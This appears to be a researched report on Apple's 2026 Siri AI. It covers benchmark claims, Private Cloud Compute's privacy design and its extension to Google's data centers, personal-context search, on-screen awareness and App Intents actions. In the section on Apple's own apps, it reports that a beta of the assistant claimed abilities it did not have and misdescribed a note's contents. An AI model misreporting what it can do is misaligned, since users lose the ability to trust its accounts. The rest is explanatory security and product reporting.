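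For the remaining results, Apple published only relative improvements. Overall satisfaction with responses was about 36 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for the 2025 server model, and Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by another 10 percent for text and 14 percent for images. In math the gain was also 14 percent. Without the underlying scores, it is hard to tell how good any of the models are. The 36 and 10 percent gains compound to about 50 percent. If Apple measured satisfaction as a percentage of responses, and in the same way both times, the 2025 model satisfied the graders at most about two-thirds of the time, because a higher rate would put Cloud Pro above 100 percent.

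Apple did not report how many prompts or graders it used, or how often the graders agreed. In its 2025 report, Apple found that human graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30 percent of a sample of comparisons, mostly subjective or difficult ones. Disagreement on that scale could not explain the result for AFM 3 Cloud, but it is a reason to give small differences little weight.

The bigger weakness is that Apple compared the new models only with its own earlier systems, whereas the year before it had also published comparisons with other developers' open models of similar size. The 2025 server model was also easy to beat. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports independent tests in which it scored noticeably below Apple's published results when given five solved examples before each question, and close to them when given no examples but asked to reason step by step.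 In both cases it was far behind the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the gap was even wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many subjects. AFM 3 Cloud could therefore be a huge improvement for Apple's customers and still be worse than a free chatbot.

Apple promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer." The previous year's report came out on July 17, less than six weeks after WWDC (Apple, 2025). The new one had apparently still not appeared by early December 2026, and Apple has given no reason. In late October, six weeks after the release of iOS 27, Simon compiled his own description of Core Advanced because Apple had not published a model card, which usually gives a model's basic properties and test results.

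## How Siri AI's requests are kept private in Apple's and Google's data centers

When Siri AI uses a server model, personal data such as an email with flight details has to leave the device. Federighi promised that Apple never stores such requests and that nobody can read them. That promise depends on Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a design in which the server decrypts each request, because a language model needs the readable text to answer it. The design protects privacy by controlling what can happen to that readable copy. This differs from the end-to-end encryption Apple uses for iMessage, where only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message and Apple's servers pass it on unread.

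### From the phone to the server and back

Software on the device first decides whether a request needs a server. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a paper by researchers at two German universities, reverse-engineered Apple's 2025 software. It found that the software made this decision without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything on the device. Proofreading a text ran on the Mac, while summarizing an email on request used a server.

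Apple uses blind signatures to restrict this free service to real Apple devices without learning whose request it is processing. The device creates a random token and disguises it mathematically. An Apple service checks that the device may use PCC and signs the disguised token. The device then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. When the device later presents the token, Apple can verify its own signature but can't tell which device it signed the token for. The device exchanges this long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. The tokens also let Apple limit use. The German researchers reached the limit after about 1,000 requests.

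Next, the device gets a short list of free PCC servers from a load balancer, a computer that distributes work. It then checks each server's identity and software, a process called attestation. When a server starts, its chip calculates short codes, called measurements, from the software it loads. Changing the software changes the codes. The server sends the device its measurements, signed with a key that never leaves a separate security processor in the chip. The device checks that Apple has certified the server and that the measurements match a release in the transparency log, a public list from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. If either check fails, the device sends that server nothing.

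The device then encrypts the request so that only the servers in the group can decrypt it, and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the device's internet address but cannot read the request, and the PCC servers that decrypt it receive only the relay's address. Apple and the relay company would have to combine their records to link a request to the device's address.

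One server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. If it needs to use other PCC servers, it checks their attestations on the device's behalf. Some tasks also need data from outside PCC. For these, Apple's documentation, archived by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists private information retrieval. This technique fetches a record without revealing to the outside server which one it was.

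The server deletes each request after answering it. The software also regularly discards the areas of memory it used for requests, in case a programming error leaves data behind. It encrypts the server's storage with a key that changes at every restart, so a restart makes any leftover files unreadable.

### The five requirements and the attacks behind them

Apple built these steps around five requirements. One of them, stateless computation, is that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward. An attacker who later breaks into a server should therefore find no data from earlier requests.

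In 2024 Apple promised to delete everything once it had returned the response, but Siri AI's conversations complicate that promise. In July 2026 Apple added a "Multi-Turn Agent" to its documentation, which manages conversations over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state." The server can apparently hold some information between messages. Apple could still keep the promise in spirit if the server deletes that information when the conversation ends, but "stateless" no longer describes the system very well.

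The second requirement, enforceable guarantees, means that the data must be protected by technology, not just by company rules. In an ordinary cloud service, a load balancer may decrypt traffic, and an engineer looking for a fault could accidentally record thousands of requests. PCC's load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt requests, so the same mistake would record only encrypted data.

Administrators are another risk because they can usually log in to a running server to repair it, so ransomware gangs try to steal their passwords. Apple requires that PCC allow no privileged runtime access, so it left remote login and debugging tools out of the servers and prevented anyone from adding them while a server is running. Staff receive only a fixed set of measurements and logs.

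Non-targetability protects against an attacker who has taken over one server, perhaps by tampering with its hardware, and wants to read the requests of a particular politician or journalist. Because neither the load balancer nor the server receives the person's identity, the attacker cannot steer those requests to the compromised server. That server can decrypt only the small share of requests encrypted for a group of servers that includes it. To get one person's data, the attacker would have to attack much of the system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

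The last requirement, verifiable transparency, protects users from Apple itself. A company could show researchers harmless software and run a different version that records everything. Apple therefore promised to publish the software of every PCC release, along with some source code and tools for running a simulated PCC server on a Mac. Attestation connects the published software to what the real servers run. However, Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so devices may trust software for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

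### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation identifies a program but does not prove what the program does. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) expresses the device's test as a formula. If B is the server's software, m(B) its measurement and L the log, the device accepts B when the attestation of m(B) is valid and m(B) ∈ L, whether or not B keeps data.

To demonstrate the gap, the researchers built two small servers that imitated PCC's checks and processed 27 photographs. Both servers passed the checks and returned identical pictures, but one also calculated how training on each photograph would change a model's parameters, and kept the result. About 48 KB of these numbers was enough to reconstruct, almost without error, the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph that the model had received.

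Husain and Nguyen studied Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photo came from a real iPhone camera, but Siri's requests rely on the same kind of test. Husain and Nguyen do not accuse Apple of secretly learning from anyone's data. In their experiment, the program with extra code was on the approved list from the start. To use such a program, Apple would have to enter it in the public log and then publish it, and a researcher might find the extra code.

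The promise that PCC keeps nothing therefore depends on people inspecting the software, which is difficult. Apple publishes much of it only in compiled form, without the names that programmers gave its parts. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* also notes that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source code to confirm that the published versions match it.

### The move to Google's data centers

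In the original PCC, Apple designed the chip, the server and the operating system. Cloud Pro, the model for Siri AI's most demanding requests, runs on Nvidia graphics processors in Google's data centers. Cloud companies normally divide a computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and run host software underneath them that can read their memory. With that arrangement, Google could in principle read Apple's requests.

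Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's version, TDX, isolates and encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host software cannot read it. Nvidia's version protects data on its Blackwell graphics processors and as it moves to and from them. Both companies' chips can also attest that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with them. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google contributes Titan, a security chip that checks the server as it starts.

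NVIDIA promises that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders," can look at people's conversations. Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, was more cautious at a conference that June. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple considers confidential computing insufficient by itself. Krstić presented a four-level scale for cloud AI. At level 0, users can rely only on the company's policies. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable servers, and level 2 adds anonymous requests and public verification. Only level 3 includes defenses against hardware tampering and sophisticated attacks on the chips.

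Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes several such defenses. One bases attestation on two roots of trust from independent vendors, at least for components that could leak user data. A root of trust is the hardware on which all later checks depend. If an attacker could forge reports from one vendor's chip, reports from the other vendor's chip would still reveal the forgery.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. Nobody can change or delete an existing entry without detection, so a secretly substituted server should be noticeable. Apple alone approves the software, and if Google installed a modified version, iPhones would not send it anything.

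### Whether the guarantees are unchanged

Apple wrote that its core requirements for PCC "remain exactly the same," but Apple has to meet them with different machines.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* stresses that Apple neither owns nor operates the new hardware. Some of Apple's own PCC servers were already in other companies' buildings, including those of Equinix and Digital Realty, but Apple makes those servers itself. It takes detailed images of their components, seals the cases with a tamper switch and inspects the machines again on arrival while an outside observer watches. Google, by contrast, owns both the building and the servers, designed one of the security chips and helped write the host software.

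Apple answers this concern with the ledger, the two roots of trust and its control of the software. These protect well against a Google employee who installs altered software. They protect less fully against compromised hardware, because a ledger can show that someone replaced a server but not whether the server was sound to begin with. Apple did not explain in June how it inspects Google's machines before adding them.

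Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to do something that Apple would have fought in court. Apple's June article does not discuss this. If PCC works as designed, Google has no readable requests to hand over. An order to tamper with the machines would be more dangerous, though Google would still have to get past Apple's software approval and the other vendor's attestation.

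Husain and Nguyen point out that users now have to trust more vendors, more firmware (the software built into chips) and more supply chains. Converge Digest therefore goes too far in concluding that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud." Two roots of trust make it harder to forge an attestation, but a flaw in either the Intel or the Nvidia chip could be enough to leak data.

Confidential computing also has known weaknesses. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses, without breaking the encryption. Google announced a vulnerability in TDX firmware in its Google Cloud *Release notes* on August 11, 2026, while people were testing Siri AI. It had announced another in February. Neither notice classifies the vulnerability as a side-channel attack or mentions PCC.

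Apple replies that it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop these attacks. Many of them require control of the host software, so Apple applies its rules on transparency and administrator access to that software too. If an attacker changed it, the server should fail attestation. This is a good defense against software attacks, but it probably helps less against someone who can open the server and attach equipment to its memory. In that case, Apple depends more on physical security and on the attacker not knowing whose requests the server will receive.

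The clearest problem with the claim is that the new servers did not yet have every protection when Apple made the announcement. In the same article, Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. People who tested Siri AI that summer may therefore have sent personal data to these servers before the protections were complete. Apple deserves credit for disclosing this, and it did call the period a preview, but it did not list the missing protections, so testers could not judge the risk.

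### What outsiders have checked

Before Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, the German researchers confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol. They also found that the model's replies did not depend on earlier requests. This is what one would expect if the servers keep nothing, although a server could store data without using it in its answers.

The researchers found that the token checks were looser than Apple had documented. For example, a Mac could use another Mac's tokens, and one-time tokens worked between two and five times. These faults mainly affect Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. The researchers also found that a value stored with the tokens can be used to tell which requests came from the same device. The practical risk to privacy is small, because only the server processing a request receives everything needed to link them. Apple thanked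 the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a more serious flaw that could let an attacker write files to a PCC server as it started and redirect its operational data (Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026)). Apple paid him $150,000, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that such rewards range from $50,000 to $1 million. MITRE's public catalog of vulnerabilities shows that Apple had fixed the flaw by May 18 (*CVE-2026-20685*), three weeks before it announced the extension to Google.

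The case supports both sides of the argument about attestation. The flawed software was Apple's own, so devices would have accepted it as genuine. But Selmanaj found the flaw with the simulated server that Apple provides to researchers, which is how verifiable transparency is supposed to work. In August 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open in its bug-bounty program, because unchecked AI-generated reports were flooding it. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, mentions concerns that the limit could delay credible reports.

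Apple has also published an audit by the accounting firm EY, dated June 25, 2026. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective, but it examined only the provisioning of PCC servers, the process in which each machine must pass five checks before Apple certifies it for service. The audit covered servers with Apple's chips from May 2025 through April 2026, so it provides no evidence about Google Cloud. EY also excluded the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services, as well as the security measures of the companies that house some of the servers.

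An outside review of Private AI Compute, Google's comparable system, examined the technology in much more depth than EY attempted for PCC. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the review, which included the attestation, the encryption, the relay that hides users' IP addresses and some of the source code.

### The Security Guide and research access

In June, Apple promised to publish all the software for PCC on Google Cloud, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It also promised to update the PCC Security Guide, its public technical manual, and to publish details of the research program "later this year."

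Apple expanded the guide's front page on July 7, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), but none of the topics it listed had Google Cloud in the title. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* records that the page changed on August 14 and had not changed again by October 21, more than five weeks after Siri AI's release. Apple could have added information to the guide's other pages without changing the front page. A major section on Google Cloud would normally appear in the list of topics, though, so Apple had probably not published the promised update by then.

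There is less evidence about research access. In November, Husain and Nguyen described only the simulated server for Apple's chips and wrote that researchers could not run programs of their choice on the live PCC servers. That does not rule out a more limited research mode on Google's machines. Apple had set itself a deadline of the end of 2026 for the guide and the program details, which was still a few weeks away in early December.

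## How Siri AI uses personal data and the screen, compared with the 2024 promises

A phone holds far more messages, photos and files than a language model can read each time someone asks a question. Siri AI therefore uses the semantic index that Apple described in 2024 to select a few relevant items, such as an email with flight details, which it can then pass to a server model. AI developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

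### The index

The index is part of Spotlight, and a version of it existed before Siri AI. Federighi said in 2025 that the demonstrations Apple filmed for the 2024 keynote already used "real semantic search," according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). Apple rebuilt the index for iOS 27. It told developers that new content now becomes searchable "almost immediately," according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026).

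An ordinary index records which words occur in which items. A search for a friend's TV recommendation could therefore miss the message "You have to see Slow Horses," which contains neither "TV" nor "recommend." Semantic search compares meanings instead. Usually, a small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software turns the question into a list q in the same way and compares it with each item's list d, often by calculating (q · d) / (|q| |d|). The result is close to 1 if the two texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

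Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a WWDC 2026 session for developers, describes what the index can match but not how it calculates matches. In one example, a request for messages "about movies" also finds messages that mention only a film's title.

Apps add their content to the index as app entities, which are structured descriptions of individual items such as messages or calendar events. Each entity specifies the item's type, how the app identifies it and which of its properties matter, such as a message's text and author. The developer also matches each entity to one of Apple's schemas, which are standard descriptions of common things. This lets Siri AI treat a name as the sender of a message rather than just a word in it.

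The app has to keep its index entries up to date. If someone deletes a message but the app leaves its entry in place, Siri AI could answer from the deleted message. Developers can also leave content out of the index if there is too much of it, it changes too quickly or it is on a server. Apple's sample music app indexes playlists but not songs. To search unindexed content, Siri AI passes the request to the app, which does its own search. Dan Niemeyer, the Apple engineer who presented the session on schemas, said that developers who choose a simple text search of this kind give up semantic understanding.

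### Finding Paul's recommendation

All Things How's *iOS 27 vs iOS 26* reports that Apple demonstrated personal context with questions such as "what TV show did Paul say I should watch?" To answer, Siri AI has to work out that the user wants the name of a program Paul recommended, and which Paul the user means. It matches the name to a contact. If several contacts have similar names, Siri may ask the user to choose from a list, at least before it sends a message.

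It then searches the index for items from Paul that are close in meaning to a TV recommendation. Suppose it finds three messages: last week's about *Slow Horses*, one from 2024 in which Paul praised *The Bear*, and one about a television he wants to sell. A model receives these messages and the question. It should recognize that the message about the television isn't a recommendation and that *Slow Horses* is the more recent suggestion. Siri AI then gives the title and links to the message. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) found that Siri AI cited its sources for every question, which makes its answers easy to check.

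Paul's messages may leave the phone during this process, because if a model on Private Cloud Compute writes the answer, the messages must be sent to it. Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) says that Siri AI never sends anything involving personal context to the cloud, but that is true only of the index.

The search fails if Paul mentioned the show over dinner or in an app that doesn't add its messages to the index, or if the phone hasn't finished indexing. The model may then receive only the old message about *The Bear* and, without indicating any doubt, recommend a show the user finished long ago.

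Siri AI can also mistake one person for another. Gizmodo's reviewer had never told it who his girlfriend was, so it had to infer this from indirect evidence. It correctly identified her and described her taste in food from his notes and her old messages, but a few times it mistook her for his sister when he asked for group photos. A user who knows two people with the same name could have the same problem.

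Dates are difficult because an old message can match a question just as well as a new one, so the software has to consider the date separately. When Cult of Mac's tester asked about a dessert he had made for a party "a while back," Siri AI found the right one, a strawberry pretzel salad, but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. A more specific question may help. MacRumors gives the example "What was that movie my brother told me to watch last week?", which limits the search to a few days.

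Sometimes the search returns too much. In *I Let Siri AI Show Me Around San Francisco*, Reece Rogers reported for WIRED that he asked for photos of himself eating hot pot with friends and got them, along with pictures of the group in a hot tub. He could see that mistake immediately, but a wrong item is harder to notice if a model has worked it into a written answer. In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), the tester asked what was happening nearby that weekend. Siri AI answered with the tester's own calendar and an event from a marketing email, which it described only as "a ticketed show" until the tester asked what the event was.

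Cult of Mac's tester has a spreadsheet of 49 computers, but Siri AI said there were two, and named two that he no longer owned. A search that gives the model only the most relevant passages would produce this kind of error, because the model can't count a table's rows from an extract. The test doesn't show whether that happened.

### How long indexing took

After the update to iOS 27, a phone has to index everything on it once. Apple warned in August that this could take hours or days, depending on how much data the phone holds, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026). Indexing goes faster when the device is idle, plugged in and online, partly because the phone may have to download old email first.

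Some people who installed the June beta waited longer than that. A user of Apple's developer forum wrote in *iPhone 16 pro still says "Indexing in progress" after 29 hours* that the phone seemed to be stuck. Rogers' iPhone 16 Pro Max took a little over a week, according to WIRED's *Siri AI Hands On*, while the phone MacTrast (2026) tested was only halfway through after a week. In another forum thread, *Indexing won’t finish*, the owner of an iPhone 17 Pro Max reported that search results were still incomplete after several restarts.

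People whose phones indexed overnight had less reason to write about it, so the typical wait was probably shorter than in these cases. The delays still make the early tests less conclusive, because when Siri AI failed to find something in June, the item may not have been indexed yet.

Apple later did some of the work early by using iOS 26.6, the last update before iOS 27, to prepare the index, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing*.

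Every device builds its own index. According to Apple's *If searching your Mac returns unexpected results*, the index "never leaves your device" and Apple doesn't share it with the user's other devices. This is good for privacy, but someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has to wait for all three to finish indexing. The same question could also get different answers on each device, because Siri AI on the phone may not find a file that exists only on the Mac, even though the user can continue the same conversation on both.

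### Which data Siri AI can search

Siri AI searches the data in Apple's main apps, including Mail, Messages, Photos, Calendar, Notes, Reminders and Files. Joanna Stern, who tested it for a week, asked what she could usefully work on that day and got suggestions based on her calendar, her messages and a voicemail. On a trip to the beach, she asked which souvenirs her children would like. She called the answer "pretty dead-on" in the video summarized by 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*, and Siri AI cited her messages as its source of information about the children. Users who discussed the first beta said they also got answers from journal entries, browsing history and Wallet transactions, but not from their health or workout data.

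Personal context now also works without the user asking a question. For example, when someone calls an airline, a feature named Call Context can display the confirmation code from Mail, according to Apple's product page.

Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if their developers add content to Spotlight, which some had done by July. In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, the reviewer typed "Black Clover," the name of a series, and Siri AI brought up the episode he had last watched on the streaming app Crunchyroll. But it found his delivery emails only through Apple's Mail app, not through the Gmail app he normally uses. Gmail users can add their account to Apple's app, and Stern was considering switching to Apple Mail because of Siri AI.

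This limit explains much of the difference between testers' opinions. Mayo, in *The New Siri AI*, called the assistant "solid at personal context queries." MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* concluded after a month that Siri AI was probably not right for the reviewer yet, partly because it lacked support for third-party apps. An assistant limited to Apple's apps has much less information about someone who uses Gmail and WhatsApp than about someone who uses Mail and Messages. Users can also exclude apps from the search.

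### What Siri AI reads from the screen

On-screen awareness lets people refer to something they are looking at as "this" or "the third one." Without help from the app, Siri AI can read the text on the display, but its understanding is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels," Apple engineer Antonio Cancio told developers at WWDC. On the music app's album page he showed, Siri AI could read the song titles but could not play the songs, and it might not be able to name the artist because the name didn't appear on the page.

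The app has this information, but the data behind its display is private to the app, according to Apple's documentation. Developers can share it by labeling what they show with the same app entities they use for the index. Siri AI can then identify a line on the screen as a particular song, along with who recorded it and which actions apply to it.

If the screen shows one main item, such as a document or the current song, the developer needs to add only one label. If it shows several, the developer labels each one. For long lists, the app supplies labels only when Siri AI needs them. These labels also cover items that the user has selected and then scrolled out of view. An app that draws its own graphics, such as a board of sticky notes, can report where each note is.

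Siri AI may also have trouble with a request if it takes too long to identify the items on the screen. If someone looking at a list of songs says "play the third one," it may ask what the user means or play something else. Cancio recommended that apps be able to supply short text descriptions of the visible items, which is faster than loading all their data.

Apple's 2024 example, "Add this address to his contact card," shows why the labels are useful. Siri AI can read the address from the pixels of the message, but it needs to identify the sender to know whose card to update. A label on the message can lead to the right contact even when the screen shows only a first name or nickname.

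Visual Intelligence, by contrast, only analyzes a picture, such as a screenshot. This works with any app and is good for questions like "What kind of plant is this?" But a screenshot of a playlist shows only the songs' names, without linking them to the files in the app, and leaves out any song that has scrolled out of view.

In an app without labels, on-screen awareness relies on little more than a screenshot. In the forum thread *WebKit interop with AppIntents*, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri also gets web pages inside apps as pixels unless the developer adds a label, which can include a text version of the page.

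There is little published evidence of how well this works. When Cult of Mac's tester asked where an Instagram picture had been taken, Siri AI identified the Convocation Center in Athens, Ohio, as the Georgia Museum of Art in Athens, Georgia, which is also a brick building. If the post included its location, a label from Instagram could have prevented the mistake.

### The comparison with 2024

Apple's 2026 examples are similar but not identical to those from 2024, and the testers used their own data, so the comparison is only approximate.

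| Shown in 2024 | Announced in 2026 | What testers could do | Still missing or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal context: Mom's flight, from an email and live tracking | Finding details in old emails, such as a hotel confirmation number | Find the user's own flight to London, with its times (Gizmodo) | Another person's flight; a live arrival time |
| Personal context: lunch plan from a text message | Finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message | Find a breakfast plan and the recipe in a group chat (Cult of Mac) | The same in apps that don't add messages to the index |
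| Personal context: playing the podcast that Jamie recommended | Finding the TV show that Paul recommended | Identify a podcast episode from a vague description (Cult of Mac) | Finding a friend's recommendation and playing it in one request |
| On-screen awareness: adding an address in a message to a contact card | Suggesting what to bring to a potluck mentioned in a text | Get an answer about an Instagram picture, but a wrong one (Cult of Mac) | The contact card; full understanding of apps without labels |

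The 2024 demonstration that Siri AI comes closest to matching is the lunch plan. Cult of Mac's tester asked what he had promised to make for a group breakfast, and Siri AI found his message offering chocolate chip banana pancakes and a hash brown casserole. When he asked which casserole recipe the group had chosen, it showed him that too. Like Peterson's lunch reservation, the plan was in a text message, and the follow-up question depended on the first answer.

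The flight question is a harder test, and Siri AI has passed only part of it. Siri AI gave Gizmodo's reviewer the departure and arrival times of a flight he was taking the following week. To do so, it had to pick the right trip from his mailbox, which was one of the difficulties Gruber had pointed out in 2025. But those times were in the email, whereas Peterson wanted to know when her mother would actually land, which requires Siri to check the flight's current status. Apple did not repeat this example in its June press release on Siri AI.

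The podcast request combines a search with an action. The tester at Cult of Mac had spent several minutes searching Google for an episode of the show *Connected* with a lot of numbers in its title. Siri AI identified it immediately and gave him links. But he described the episode himself, whereas in Apple's example Siri had to find out from a message or an email which one Jamie meant.

None of this establishes how often Siri AI gets such questions right. Cult of Mac's article describes five requests that relied on the tester's own messages, emails and files. Siri AI answered three correctly, found the right dessert but the wrong date in one, and miscounted the computers in the other. That looks similar to the success rate of two-thirds to 80 percent that Walker reported inside Apple in 2025, but five examples chosen for an article can't establish a rate. Unlike in 2024, anyone with a supported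 phone could now repeat the tests.

On-screen awareness is harder to judge because much of it depends on other companies. Apple (2024) promised only that Siri would understand and act on content "in more apps over time." According to Apple's documentation, developers could add labels to their apps from iOS 18.2, released in December 2024. This was long before Siri could use the labels, and developers had little reason to add them until they could test them with Siri. Even in 2026, some were unsure what the system could do. A developer whose app displays a single image had labeled it as Apple's instructions required, and asked on the forum whether Siri could send it to another app at all (*Is .appEntityIdentifier + Transferable the intended way*).

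## How Siri AI takes actions in Apple's and other companies' apps

A label can identify an image on the screen, but Siri AI needs an action to send the image to someone. It gets its actions from App Intents, which has worked on iPhones since iOS 16, released in 2022, according to Apple's *App Intents*. People can also run the same actions from widgets, Spotlight and Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. With Siri AI, a language model selects which actions to run.

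### From a request to an action

Developers describe each action in their app's code. The description names the action, lists its parameters (the values it needs, such as a recipient and a text) and includes the code that carries it out. At WWDC 2026, Niemeyer demonstrated this with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app whose contacts are fictional unicorns. He asked Siri to send Glow the message "What movies do you recommend?" Apple's sessions for developers describe roughly these steps:

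1. The model selects UnicornChat's action for sending messages and fills in the two parameters.
2. The system looks for Glow among the app's contacts.
3. The system estimates the risk of the action and, if it is high, asks the user to confirm.
4. The app sends the message without opening on the screen.
5. The app returns the sent message to the system as the result.

This resembles the old Siri's forms, except that the model can fill in the blanks from the conversation, the screen or the user's data.

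Apple publishes schemas for actions as well as for entities, so sending a message works the same way in every messaging app that adopts the schemas. Some schemas depend on others. When Niemeyer gave UnicornChat only the action for sending messages, the app failed to build in Xcode. Siri AI also needs an action for drafting a message, especially when the user has to confirm it before it is sent.

A request like "email my wife this reply from Bubbles" also requires moving content from one app to another, so the first app has to export it in a form the second can use. Mail can send a picture of a landmark, but Maps needs the landmark's coordinates or address to give directions. The system passes the content between the apps, which don't control one another directly. Apple (2026) told developers it chose this arrangement for privacy and safety.

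### Why Siri AI doesn't tap through apps

Some AI agents operate an app much as a person does. Software gives the model a picture of the screen, the model chooses where to tap or what to type, and the software performs that action and takes a new picture. Such an agent can use almost any app, even if the developer hasn't added support for agents.

But it needs many steps, and each one can go wrong. If an order takes ten taps and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes about 60 percent of orders without a mistake, though it may notice and correct some mistakes. A new button or an unexpected pop-up can also confuse the agent.

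With App Intents, the same order could be a single action that works regardless of the app's layout. The system can also determine in advance whether an action deletes or sends something, which is harder to do from a tap on a button. However, Siri AI can use only the actions developers have provided. Google is taking a similar approach on Android with a system called AppFunctions, according to NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents Siri AI* (2026).

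Websites don't offer App Intents, so Apple's agent for replacing weak passwords has to work through each site's own pages.

### The concert example

Rockwell's demonstration about Suki Waterhouse's concert combined questions with actions. Siri AI could answer the questions about the date and ticket lottery from the web, but setting the reminder required an action in the Reminders app. Rockwell then asked for the artist's latest single, and Siri played it in Apple Music, according to iDrop News' *Meet Siri AI*. To do that, the model had to identify the artist from the conversation, find her newest single and pass it to the Music app's action for playing songs.

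All Things How described this as chaining tasks. It was one conversation, but Rockwell pressed the side button and made a new request for each step, so he planned the sequence himself. Carrying out several actions after a single request is harder, because the model has to plan the order and use the result of one action in the next.

MacStories tested a beta version of Siri AI in July and found that it could often handle several requests at once, such as setting multiple timers with one command. But when the reviewer asked it to get his latest screenshot and put a frame around it with a shortcut, it chose the wrong screenshot and said it could not perform the two actions in sequence. When he typed a request for Phoebe Bridgers' newest single, Siri AI gave him an EP from two years earlier, but it answered correctly when he asked aloud.

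### What Apple added for developers in 2026

An app's action normally has 30 seconds to finish, whether it starts from Siri, a shortcut or a widget. That is enough time to create a reminder but not to upload a large file. A one-gigabyte video, for example, takes almost seven minutes to upload at 20 megabits per second. In Apple's *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework* (2026), an engineer described an action for uploading travel photos that kept failing because it ran past the limit.

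Developers can now mark such an action as long-running. It must then report its progress, which the iPhone displays with a stop button. Developers can also make an action cancellable, so that the app can clean up, for instance by deleting a half-uploaded file, if the user stops the action or the system needs the resources. These additions let a single action run longer, but they don't enable Siri AI to plan and work for hours like other AI companies' agents.

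Developers can also now give an item the same identifier on every device, so that Siri can find it when a conversation continues on another device. Otherwise, if someone asks Siri on an iPhone to add a photo to an album and then asks Siri on a Mac to tag it, the Mac may not find the photo, because each device may have given it a different identifier.

Apple also fixed a delay in actions on large collections. The system normally loads every item's full details before running an action, even if the app needs only the identifiers. In Apple's example, tagging 1,000 photos became almost instant once the system passed only the identifiers.

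Apps can also report actions that people take in them manually. If someone often messages a certain friend in UnicornChat, Siri AI may learn to use that app for that friend without being told. Apple warned developers that the system may ignore apps that report too much.

### Actions in Apple's own apps

Apple says on its product page that Siri AI can edit a message the user has just sent. In June, Apple showed Siri AI taking camping recommendations from an email and adding them to a packing list in Notes, according to Axios. In another example, Siri AI found a contact's new address in a message and planned the route in Maps.

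MacStories' tests in July had mixed results. In Reminders, Siri AI could fetch tasks from particular sections of a list. The reviewer said Claude could not do this as flexibly because it relied on an older Apple framework. But Siri AI also included a task from the wrong section. When he asked for the notes in a folder, it returned an empty list. It also said it could not get the songs from a playlist, wrongly told him that a note contained no links, and claimed abilities it did not have. Missing support from other developers can't explain these faults, because they occurred in Apple's own apps.

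The released version seems to have been better. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called it "*really* capable" after fifteen years of disappointment with Siri. His main complaint was that it was slow, taking several seconds to pause audio. A rule-based system can recognize "pause" almost immediately, so the old Siri may still have been faster for the simplest commands.

### Other companies' apps

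When Apple released Siri AI in September, the assistant could take actions in other companies' apps only if those actions fit Apple's schemas. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 domains, or categories, that work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders and search. Eight more, including books, spreadsheets and word processors, work only in Shortcuts.

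Many apps didn't fit. In June, the developer zulfishah asked in the forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* how to offer actions such as creating a tag and adding it to a contact. Another developer replied that Apple's own sample hiking app didn't fit either, so its users couldn't ask Siri AI to compare routes or choose a trail.

Apple advised developers to adopt any schemas that matched their apps' actions and to offer other actions as App Shortcuts, which Siri already supported. An Apple employee wrote in the thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* that an app can offer up to ten actions this way. A developer whose app controls loudspeakers couldn't find a suitable schema for requests like "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4". One participant in the hiking discussion suggested, without having tested it, that an app could contain its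 own AI agent and present it to Siri AI as a contact. Users would then operate the app by sending messages to that contact.
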